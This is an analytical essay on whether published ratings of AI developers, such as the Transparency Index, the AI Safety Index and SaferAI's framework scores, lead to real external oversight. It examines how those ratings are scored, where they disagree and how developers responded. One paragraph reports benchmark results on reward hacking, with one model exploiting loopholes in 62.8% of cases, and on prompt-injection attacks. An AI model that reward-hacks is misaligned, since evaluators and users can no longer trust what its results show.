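# Whether public transparency and safety ratings of AI developers lead to effective external oversight

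## The ratings, and what external oversight means

A small number of companies, known as developers, build the large general-purpose AI models behind today's chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. People outside these companies learn about their work mostly from the technical reports, usage policies, test results and safety frameworks that the developers choose to publish. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a result crosses a threshold. Since 2023, universities and non-profit groups have reviewed this material and published ratings, which are scores or grades that compare named developers.

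Some raters hope to do more than inform. SaferAI, a French non-profit, wants its ratings to "enhance the accountability of private actors shaping the development of AI", according to a statement in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*. A score cannot do that alone. Someone outside the company must also be able to require it to answer questions and to impose consequences for a bad answer.

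### The main ratings

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, measures only disclosure. For the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) used public information to score ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how each built its flagship model, what the model can do and how people use it. Meta scored highest, with 54 out of 100, and the average was 37. The project published further editions in 2024 and 2025.

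The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates AI developers on their conduct as well as their disclosure. The institute, a non-profit that also campaigns on AI policy, gathers evidence on nine developers under 37 indicators. A panel of seven academics and advocates then gives each developer letter grades in six domains. The July 2026 edition was the fourth since November 2024. In it, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

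SaferAI looks at something narrower. Its first ratings, which Chow (2024) reported in TIME that October, drew on all of a developer's public documents. By its second round, which Semafor covered in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), it had switched to scoring only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. It scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

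AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Stein-Perlman, whose *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) described the site as unfunded and unaffiliated. He listed actions that developers could take to improve safety and judged some of the leading companies against the list. In May 2025 he announced a rebuilt scorecard in his *AI Lab Watch* newsletter. He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

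The last of the five ratings was done only once. In 2023 and 2024 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 16 technology companies, covering areas such as adversarial testing and the security of model weights (the files that constitute a trained model). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had kept them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. Two of the four researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also led the Transparency Index, so the five ratings are not all independent of one another.

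These ratings all score companies, whereas the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, tests models by running them as autonomous agents through 17 benchmarks. A single company grade would hide how much Google DeepMind's results varied. Some of the tests measure reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 62.8% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%, according to iAfrica, which retold a TechCrunch report. Yet Google DeepMind also had the best result on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Its Gemini 4 Argon gave way within 15 attacks only 2.3% of the time.

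An advantage of such a test is that a developer cannot raise its result by writing a better policy. But a reward-hacking rate does not show who inside Google DeepMind has the authority to stop a release, or whether that person would use it. The two kinds of evidence also overlap a little in practice, since the Future of Life Institute includes benchmark results in the material it gives its panel.

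### Transparency, answerability and sanction

Transparency means that information about a developer's practices is public, whether or not anyone has checked it. It does not imply good conduct. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate this with the pay of workers who label training data. Under their method, a developer that discloses a wage of one cent an hour earns the point for wages, while one that pays $20 an hour without disclosing it does not.

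Researchers who study governments and aid agencies have long asked whether information of this kind makes anyone accountable. Jonathan Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, challenged the usual assumption that it does. He argued that transparency works through shame, so it may not affect people who feel none. He thought it more useful to ask which kinds of transparency lead to which kinds of accountability, and under what conditions.

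Fox calls transparency "opaque" when an institution releases information that does not reveal how it behaves, and "clear" when people can get reliable information about its performance. Accountability is "soft" when the institution has to explain itself and "hard" when someone can also penalize it. The research service GSDRC calls these two components answerability, the ability to demand a justification, and enforceability, the ability to sanction. Both accounts were written with public bodies in mind, but the distinctions also apply fairly well to companies.

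Safety frameworks contain a lot of opaque transparency. Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for actions as serious as pausing development. Readers cannot predict from such wording what the developer would do. Raters can mark it down, as SaferAI does, and this tells the public that the policy is vague, but the policy stays vague until the developer rewrites it.

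All ten developers replied when the Transparency Index team sent them their scores before publication, and eight contested some of those scores. But no law obliged them to reply, and the team could impose no penalty beyond the score itself. External oversight requires scrutiny by people outside the developer who can obtain answers and whose findings can have consequences. By that standard, raters can at most supply information to overseers.

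That could still be a valuable role. Zúñiga (2018), in *Does more transparency improve accountability?*, reviewed the evidence for an anti-corruption research centre and reported that transparency is in some cases a precondition of accountability. How well transparency leads to accountability depends on how far people have designed the two to support each other. That design was missing from the White House commitments. The companies made their promises in public, but as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody created a mechanism to monitor what they did next.

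### Fire alarms and the action cycle

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) responded to the complaint that the US Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies, and distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, outsiders do much of the watching. Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what an agency does, complain and seek a remedy, and it steps in when they do. Legislators have good reasons to prefer fire alarms, because patrols use up time on conduct that bothers nobody and a sample will miss many violations that people do object to. Congress may therefore be supervising agencies quite effectively even when it seems idle.

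Much of the hope for ratings of AI developers rests on their resemblance to fire alarms, but they differ from the alarms in the 1984 model in at least two ways. Complainants in that model have procedural rights, including rights to be heard and to go to court, whereas a rater of AI developers can only publish its scores. A useful alarm also points to a particular problem. SaferAI gave eight of the twelve developers 20% or less, so a legislator who treated a low score as an alarm would have alarms about most of the industry at once, with little guidance on where to start.

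Even a well-placed alarm needs someone to respond. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that scholars had learned much about the institutional mechanisms of political control but far less about when individual legislators decide to intervene. They also stressed that these mechanisms sometimes fail unless legislators intervene.

The other model comes from Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil's *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of laws that make organisations publish information in order to change their behaviour. It has no overseer at the centre. Disclosure works, in their account, through an "action cycle":

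1. An organisation discloses information, and the people it is meant for notice and understand it.
2. Those users change what they do, for instance by buying from someone else.
3. The organisation notices the change and connects it with the disclosure.
4. It improves its practices in response.

The cycle can break at any of these points, and Fung, Graham and Weil concluded that it holds best where the information fits into decisions that both sides already make routinely. For example, a hospital comparing AI developers before signing a contract might reject one because of a poor safety grade. That completes the hospital's half of the cycle, but if it never tells the developer why, the developer sees a lost sale, perhaps blames the price, and changes nothing about safety.

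Users also need a better developer to switch to. In the July 2026 edition, no developer got more than a C- in what the Future of Life Institute calls existential safety, which concerns preparation for catastrophic loss of control over AI. A customer who cared most about that domain had only poorly graded developers to choose from.

### What the raters expect to happen

Bommasani and colleagues give a more detailed theory of change than most raters do. They expect the index to work in two ways.

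One way ratings can have an effect is by influencing the developers themselves. Side-by-side scores show each company where it trails its competitors, and obvious gaps become targets for public pressure. "The Foundation Model Transparency Index" particularly emphasizes responsible-AI teams, the employees who handle ethics and safety. In the paper's view, some companies keep quiet on certain subjects simply because nobody there has considered whether to disclose, and a list of 100 indicators, with reasons for each, helps these teams argue for disclosure. Repeating the index then makes improvement visible.

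The other route is through standards and law. Policymakers can use the indicators to choose what to require and define it precisely, and the scores to decide which developers to regulate and where to direct limited enforcement effort. The paper also urges companies that build on or resell the models to press for disclosure in contract negotiations, since these customers bring developers users and revenue.

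Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI give a similar list. They add that comparing developers shows which measures are feasible, so once one developer has adopted a measure, its rivals will find it harder to call it impractical. The researchers say regulators, investors, business customers and campaign groups are likely to use their scores.

Much of this improvement could happen without external oversight. If a developer's safety team reads the index, persuades its managers and publishes a longer report, the developer becomes more transparent and its score will rise, but no outsider has asked a question or imposed any consequences. The improvement may be worth having, but it is different from oversight, and a rising score is not evidence that oversight has increased.

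Transparency and ratings could even weaken external oversight. Bommasani and colleagues warn of "transparency-washing", in which a company uses disclosure to look responsible and deflect further scrutiny, or offers it to legislators in place of stricter rules. A good grade from a respected university would help a company do either.

### From a score to a consequence

If a rating is to produce oversight, five things have to happen.

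1. A rater publishes a score.
2. An intermediary notices it. Intermediaries are people or bodies that take up a rating and act on it, such as legislators, reporters, auditors and investors.
3. The intermediary acts, perhaps by questioning the developer, filing a complaint or drafting a bill.
4. Someone verifies the claim in dispute by checking it against evidence that the developer does not control. The thorough form of this is an audit, a structured check against a stated standard by a party with access to non-public evidence.
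5. A consequence follows, such as a fine, a lost contract or a legal duty to change the practice.

In SaferAI's work, Stelling and colleagues noted that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing such results. Publishing that observation is the first step toward external oversight. A reporter or legislator would then have to notice it and press xAI for an explanation. Someone with access to the company's records would have to find out whether xAI ran the tests and withheld the results, or never ran them. A regulator or large customer would then have to penalize xAI financially for the lapse.

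The chance that a score leads to a consequence falls quickly with each step required. As an illustration, if each of the four steps after publication had an even chance, about one score in sixteen would lead to a consequence. The steps are surely not independent, though, because a score that reaches a legislator with subpoena power is more likely to pass every later step. Some intermediaries will also skip a step. An investor can sell shares because of a bad grade without verifying anything. That is quick, but it can punish the wrong company, since a developer with strong internal practices and sparse documents may score below one with weak practices and good documents.

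A rating is an effective tool of oversight if it leads to scrutiny or consequences that would not have occurred without it, or to scrutiny that comes sooner or is better targeted. Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the White House commitments when they recommend that companies report what they did to fulfil each one, partly to show whether they acted differently from how they would have anyway.

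Oversight is hard to attribute to a rating because AI developers attract attention from many directions at once. Press coverage shows that someone noticed the rating, but not that it led to oversight. Better evidence would be an official letter that cites a score as the reason for its questions, or an investigation that follows up a rater's specific finding that no one else had raised.

Timing can rule out some claims of influence. The European Parliament adopted its position on the EU's AI Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, and that text already required developers to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The first Transparency Index came out later that year, so it could not have prompted the requirement. The index criticised the requirement as too vague and proposed a more specific definition. If legislators had adopted that definition,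 there would be a much stronger case that the index had influenced the law.

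## How the scores are made and what they can show

Outsiders who act on a score are trusting the raters, who use quite different methods. The Transparency Index team counts disclosures against a checklist, while the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to judge the evidence. The method affects which companies score well and how easily a reader can check the result.

### The Transparency Index, step by step

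Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators fall into three domains:

- **Upstream** (34 indicators) covers what goes into a model, such as training data, paid human labour, computing power and cost.
- **Model** (30 indicators) covers the model's design, capabilities, risks and release.
- **Downstream** (36 indicators) covers who uses the model, what the developer forbids, and how it monitors problems after release.

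Each indicator is worth one point, so the total is a count. A typical upstream indicator is whether the developer discloses how much computing power its final training run used. The team rewrote most of the list for 2025 and kept only nine indicators unchanged, which complicates comparison with earlier years.

The scoring then went through four stages.

1. **Reports.** In April 2025 the team asked 23 developers to write a report addressing every indicator, and seven did. For six others that it thought too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team wrote the reports itself after searching websites, model cards, research papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude repeated the search, and team members checked what it found.
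2. **Scoring.** Two team members separately scored each of the 1,300 combinations of developer and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion.
3. **Rebuttal.** Every developer received its draft scores and had a week to respond, including those that had sent no report. Many exchanged long emails with the team or met it by video.
4. **Publication.** The team fixed the final scores, sent the finished reports to the developers for a last check and released them.

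During the rebuttal stage, which involved a few weeks of correspondence, developers clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. Google finished five points behind Anthropic and six ahead of OpenAI, and both gaps are smaller than the average rise during rebuttal.

Scores depend even more on who writes the report. The seven developers that wrote their own averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. This is partly because a company's staff can supply facts that no outsider could find, such as an organisation chart, and partly because the companies that sent nothing were probably less open to begin with. Wan and colleagues tested the second explanation on six indicators that require public evidence, such as whether the developer publishes a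 change log. The self-reporting companies averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others 3.5. So the index partly measures willingness to take part in it. Anthropic's score of 46 rests on a report that the team wrote, so it may well understate what the company would have disclosed in its own report.

Some zeros may also be there because the searchers missed relevant material. On average, the AI agent found material the human searchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the humans found material the agent had missed on eight. The combined search is better than either alone, but there is no reason to think it caught everything.

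The team did not treat all the companies that refused to take part the same way. It gave xAI, which sent no report, a score of 14, the joint lowest, but left Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia unscored.

A developer can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the fact in question. If it does not know how much energy its training run used because its cloud provider holds the figure, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the provider. This is a sensible rule for judging a developer's candour, but the public still does not learn how much energy was used.

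### The AI Safety Index, step by step

The Future of Life Institute relies much more on judgement. For the July 2026 edition, its staff kept 35 indicators from the previous round and added two, on major safety incidents and on military use. The 37 indicators fall into six domains: ten for information sharing, nine for current harms, six for risk assessment, and four each for safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability.

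Staff chose the nine companies based on a public leaderboard of model performance on 11 April, continued investment in advanced models, and geography, since the Institute wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. They gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results and news reports. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on topics with little public information, such as whistleblower protection and the independence of outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it.

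The staff then sorted the evidence into grading sheets, one set for each domain, and sent them to the seven panellists. Each panellist graded only the domains that matched their expertise, so a domain grade can rest on fewer than seven opinions. The sheets described the standard for each grade in absolute terms, so that a company would not get a B merely for being better than its rivals. The sheets did not set weights for the indicators within a domain, so one panellist could treat outside testing as decisive for risk assessment and ignore rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, while another could do the reverse.

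The Institute averaged the panellists' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. All six domains therefore count equally, although information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four.

Unlike the Stanford-led team, the Institute does not list a rebuttal round among its steps. It publishes the evidence the panel saw but keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a C came from general agreement or from a split between an A and an F. Panellists sometimes read the same evidence differently. When assessing governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

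### From six letters to one grade

Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. The Institute uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0 and an F zero, with steps of 0.3 or 0.4 for pluses and minuses. Anthropic's domain grades convert as follows.

| Domain | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
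| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |
| **Average** | | **2.55** |

Anthropic's published score is 2.66. Judging from the published numbers, the Institute most likely averages the exact domain scores and rounds down whenever it converts a number into a letter. All nine companies have overall scores between 0.06 and 0.31 points above the average of their domain letter grades. If the Institute rounded to the nearest letter, some of the scores would probably fall below that average. The Institute also gave Anthropic a C+ (2.3), even though 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7).

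Rounding hides how close some results were. xAI failed with a score of 0.65, and 0.7 would have earned it a D-. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the Institute's report gives it a C in the table but a C+ in the text. If five panellists graded each domain, two of them could have raised OpenAI's score to 2.3 by marking it one step higher in a single domain.

Letter grades also obscure how far apart companies' scores are. xAI and Mistral both have an F, but xAI's score is closer to Alibaba Cloud's 0.87, a D-, than to Mistral's 0.33. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ for risk assessment, but the Institute reports that OpenAI leads that domain, presumably based on the unrounded scores. A customer or legislator comparing two companies would do better to use the numerical scores and ignore differences of a few hundredths.

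### Unverified claims

The Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It cannot grade some subjects at all. For instance, companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights from theft, so the panel instead looked at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models.

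The same limitation makes a low score ambiguous, because it may reflect poor practice or merely poor disclosure. For example, when Wang and colleagues looked for evidence on the White House commitments up to the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on model weight security. Wan and colleagues later found that eight of their 13 developers disclosed measures to secure model weights, and they credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures. The two groups of companies overlap only in part, and the two teams applied different standards. Still, it seems unlikely that every newly disclosed measure was new, so some of the earlier zeros probably reflected security measures that existed but had not been disclosed.

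High scores can mislead too. Among the White House commitments, the companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them, averaging 92.2%. But eight of the 16 companies earned their points by default because they made no models that produce audio or images. The other eight averaged 83.9%.

Using SaferAI's method, Stelling and colleagues score whether a safety framework contains a commitment, but they cannot tell whether the commitment is a good one. A company that sets its danger threshold too high to catch anything can score as well as one that sets it carefully. Stelling and colleagues add that outsiders would need an independent audit to know whether a company's practice matches its framework.

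Individual findings are often more useful than totals. The Institute found that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published no safety framework, which anyone can check. It also found that none of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it examined. These trials measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. A legislator could ask a company directly about that finding and judge the answer, which is much harder to do with a total score such as 2.28.

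### Why raters disagree

Four of the ratings overlap enough to compare. A dash means that the raters did not score the company.

| Developer | Transparency, out of 100 (Wan and colleagues) | AI Safety Index, out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) | Safety frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | 34% | 80% |
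| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 | 33% | 83% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 41 | 2.01 | 20% | 77% |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | 21% | 67% |
| Amazon | 39 | – | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 | 16% | – |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 | – | – |
| IBM | 95 | – | – | 53% |

Scores differ widely between raters. Google gets 20% from one and 77% from another. The rankings are much more alike. Among the four companies that all four raters scored, the AI Safety Index ranks Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each of the other three rankings differs only in that one pair of adjacent companies is swapped.

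The ratings agree less further down the list. DeepSeek ranks seventh in the AI Safety Index but fourth in the Transparency Index among the eight companies that both indexes cover. IBM has the highest score ever recorded in the Transparency Index but a middling one on the White House commitments.

In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon studied the same problem among firms that rate corporations on their environmental, social and governance record. They split the disagreement into scope, measurement and weight, a split that also works quite well for ratings of AI developers.

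**Scope** is the range of things that a rater considers. DeepSeek disclosed a fair amount about the computing resources behind its R1 model, which raised its score in the Transparency Index, but it has no safety framework or whistleblower policy, which lowered its score in the AI Safety Index. Scope also explains why AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta a point ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute this difference to their exclusive focus on frameworks, where Meta models its risks more explicitly and Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch and the Institute also consider safety research, among other things, and Google DeepMind is stronger there.

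**Measurement** is how a rater judges something that both raters consider. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it had partnerships with two child-protection organisations. They acknowledged that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation, but their rule was to credit constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. They also used only what companies had published about themselves. The Institute's panel, which also had news reports, was harsher. One panellist called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding. Both judgements are defensible under each rater's rules, but a reader who saw only one would get a rather different idea of the company.

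Members of a single team can also disagree. The two people who scored the White House commitments agreed on 75.6% of their initial yes-or-no decisions, which the paper describes as substantial. But two people guessing at random, with the same proportion of yeses, would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is only about halfway between chance and full agreement. The Transparency Index's 89.4% is roughly three-quarters of the way. Some disagreement over the White House commitments was unavoidable because they are so vague. Nobody had defined, for example, what "advancing privacy" requires.

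**Weight** is how much each part counts towards the total. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, which puts Meta ahead of Google DeepMind by 21% to 20%. If risk treatment, the dimension that covers safeguards, counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22% to 21%. Neither weighting is obviously right. Panellists for the AI Safety Index choose their own weights and keep their grades confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether a low domain grade comes from a harsh reading of the evidence or a heavy weight on one bad indicator.

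Some assessments appear to disagree only because they were made at different times. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework. By the time the Institute's panel reviewed the evidence, Anthropic had replaced that version with one that weakened its commitment to pause development, and panellists criticised the change.

### Shared evidence

Several raters put Anthropic at or near the top, but their ratings are not fully independent. For its safety frameworks domain, the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied. The panel assigns its own grades, and on this domain it placed Google DeepMind slightly above Meta, the reverse of SaferAI's order. But if SaferAI's researchers overlooked a passage in a framework, or asked the wrong question about it, the panel could easily repeat the mistake.

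The Institute also builds on AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research, takes several of its benchmarks from the Stanford centre that helped create the Transparency Index, and had support from a whistleblowing charity in analysing whistleblower policies. The Institute is open about this borrowing, which saves effort but means that four good scores are not four independent opinions.

Even raters who work separately all rely heavily on the documents that developers publish. If a model card misreported a safety test, every rater who used the card could repeat the error, and their agreement would make the error look more credible.

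### Whether the raters are independent

The Future of Life Institute grades the same companies that it campaigns about, and this overlap shows in two of its indicators. Under one, companies can earn credit for endorsing the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company that opposes such a prohibition for considered reasons loses marks for its political position, regardless of its safety practices. Under the other, companies can earn credit for answering the Institute's own survey, so a company that answers may benefit twice, from the credit for replying and from the evidence in its replies.

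The Institute's main safeguard is that the grades come from outsiders it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. This is good reassurance that staff don't adjust the results, but weaker reassurance about the choice of questions, because staff select the indicators, collect the evidence and recruit the panel. The panel includes the founder of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

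The two indicators probably have a small effect. If a panellist weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, the statement and the survey together would make up a fifth of that domain and a thirtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.14 points. That could not explain the gap of more than a full point between Anthropic and Meta. But it is more than the 0.05 points that separated xAI, which did not answer the survey, from a D-. Because the panel had no fixed weights, outsiders cannot calculate the true effect. Leaving both indicators out of the grades and reporting them separately would remove the objection with little downside.

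The Transparency Index had a possible conflict of interest because one of its leads, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the results came out. Wan and colleagues report that the team had finalized all the scores by then, that he did no further work on the project, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. These safeguards deal with the period after he joined Google, but people usually talk to an employer for some time before they start, and Bommasani was a fellow lead. The better protection is that two people scored every indicator and the team published the underlying reports, so readers can check each of Google's 41 points. Google's score was also almost exactly average and six points lower than the year before, which hardly suggests favouritism.

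SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, an Emirati technology company, and then ranked that framework third of twelve, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. They also publish a quotation and their reasoning for each of their 780 scores, which makes bias easier to spot. But even if the scoring is honest, a company that drafts its policy with a rater's help is likely to address the points the rater cares about.

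Mistral, which came last in the AI Safety Index, claims that the method penalizes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The claim has some merit. One indicator in the current harms domain concerns whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further). A developer can control fine-tuning when it sells access through its own servers, but mostly cannot once it has released the weights.

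But open weights explain little of Mistral's result. If the panel had raised Mistral's F for current harms to a B-, the best grade any company received in that domain, its overall score would have risen from 0.33 to about 0.8, still behind Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Most of its low grades have causes unrelated to open weights. It had published no safety framework or whistleblower policy, and panellists found that its leaders downplayed the risks of advanced AI.

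The claim is even weaker for the Transparency Index, where openness tends to help. Bommasani and colleagues report in their summary of the 2025 edition that developers of open models outscored the others in all three domains. Open developers averaged 50 overall and the others averaged 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for that entire lead, and the other three open developers averaged 30. Mistral scored 18 in that edition for Mistral Medium 3, whose weights it had not released.

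## How rated developers have responded

The average score in the Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. The researchers changed their method in both 2024 and 2025, so the scores are not directly comparable and don't show that developers became more open after their first poor scores and then lost interest.

### Three editions of the Transparency Index

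For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the original 100 indicators but asked 19 developers to report on themselves instead of searching for the answers. Fourteen did. The developers could include facts they had never published, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. Some probably also gained points because their staff pointed to material that the 2023 searchers had missed, so the 21-point rise in the average score reflects both new disclosure and a more complete search.

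The change in which companies were rated mattered less, since all eight developers that appeared in both editions improved, by 19 points on average. Three of them were rated on the same flagship model both times, so a newer and better-documented model cannot explain their gains. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for Jurassic-2, Meta gained six for Llama 2, and OpenAI gained one for GPT-4.

In 2025 both the indicators and the group of companies rated changed. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators and reworked another 36, often making them stricter. For example, developers had previously earned a point for describing a model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now they had to list the capabilities they had trained the model for after its initial training. Four of the 13 companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new to the index and averaged 21.5. Without them, the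 2025 average would have been 49.

The six companies in all three editions give a better comparison, although the stricter questions still affect their 2025 scores.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| **Average** | **36** | **54** | **43** |

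All six developers' scores fell in 2025, but their average remained above its 2023 level. It did so entirely because of AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had started with very low scores. The other four averaged 44.5 in 2023 and about 38 in 2025.

The change in method is unlikely to fully explain why Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Meta wrote its own report in both years, and both of its models had open weights. Google and Amazon faced the same stricter questions but lost only six and two points, respectively. Meta probably disclosed less about Llama 4 than it had about Llama 2, but because the indicators changed, it is impossible to tell how much less.

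Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret because the company wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship changed from an open model, Mistral 7B, to a closed one, Mistral Medium 3. Either change could have lowered its score by many points. Mistral earned none of the 34 points for what goes into a model, such as data and computing power.

AI21 Labs improved greatly but also withdrew some information. In 2024 it disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training run, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these for its new model. The indicators for both years cover these facts, so the omission is a real loss of transparency.

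The 2025 edition still seems to be the latest. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report from October, presents the 2025 results as current.

### Who takes part, and how hard they try

The number of developers writing reports fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025, and Wan and colleagues recruited no new ones. Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency did not suit a business that sells to other businesses, and a third that its staff were too busy. The team did not score most of the companies that declined, so refusing was probably less embarrassing than a low score would have been.

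The large developers that received scores had similar results. Five of them, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of the most advanced models. These five scored between 31 and 46 and ranked between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

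Amazon's record fits well with the idea that developers try to avoid ranking last. It came last in 2023 with 12 points, rose to 41 the next year and has stayed near there since. Anthropic's record fits less well, because it scored highest of the five without writing a report. Its position reflects what it publishes for other reasons, so it can hardly be the result of an effort to avoid last place in this table. xAI, also a large developer, sent nothing and tied for last.

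A simpler explanation for the middling scores is that some disclosures have much greater drawbacks for developers than others. Facts about training data can help copyright holders who are suing a developer, and facts about computing power can help its rivals. Publishing a usage policy has few drawbacks and may offer some legal protection. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of the 34 upstream points but did much better on the downstream indicators. A company that disclosed only information with few drawbacks would get a middling score even if it didn't care about its rank.

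xAI's next score would help to separate the two explanations. If avoiding last place matters to large developers, xAI should start answering the team's questions. If cost matters more, it should disclose more only where disclosure is cheap or the law requires it.

Wan and colleagues also conclude that the effort a company puts into the index considerably affects its score. AI21 Labs' 50-point gain on an unchanged model is good evidence for this, as is the average gain of nearly ten points during the 2025 rebuttal stage.

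If effort raises scores, a developer can aim for the easiest points without making any false statements. Some of the new information disclosed in 2024 was minor. For instance, several companies clarified that they had used no human labour to create training data. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that were not useful, and they tightened several indicators for that reason.

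The Future of Life Institute's panel faced similar problems. The four developers without safety frameworks still got some credit in that domain for signing general safety commitments, which one panellist dismissed as "generic". Meta's written whistleblower policy scored reasonably well, but the panel found that the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which a rater looking only at the policy would have missed. Considering conduct as well as documents makes a rating harder to game, but it requires evidence that companies have good reason to withhold.

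### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Institute changed less between its two most recent editions, adding two indicators and one panellist. The grades from all four editions follow, with a dash where the Institute did not grade the company.

| Developer | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
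| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

The three leaders improved between 2024 and winter 2025, then stopped improving. OpenAI's slip to a C means little, because it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. The declines at xAI and DeepSeek are more substantial. If the Institute rounds down, as its published numbers suggest, a D requires at least 1.0 points, so xAI lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53.

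Some of this may come from the two new indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, because a company could lose marks in 2026 for conduct that the panel had not considered in 2025. xAI failed the domain that contains both indicators, and panellists cited reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others, including children.

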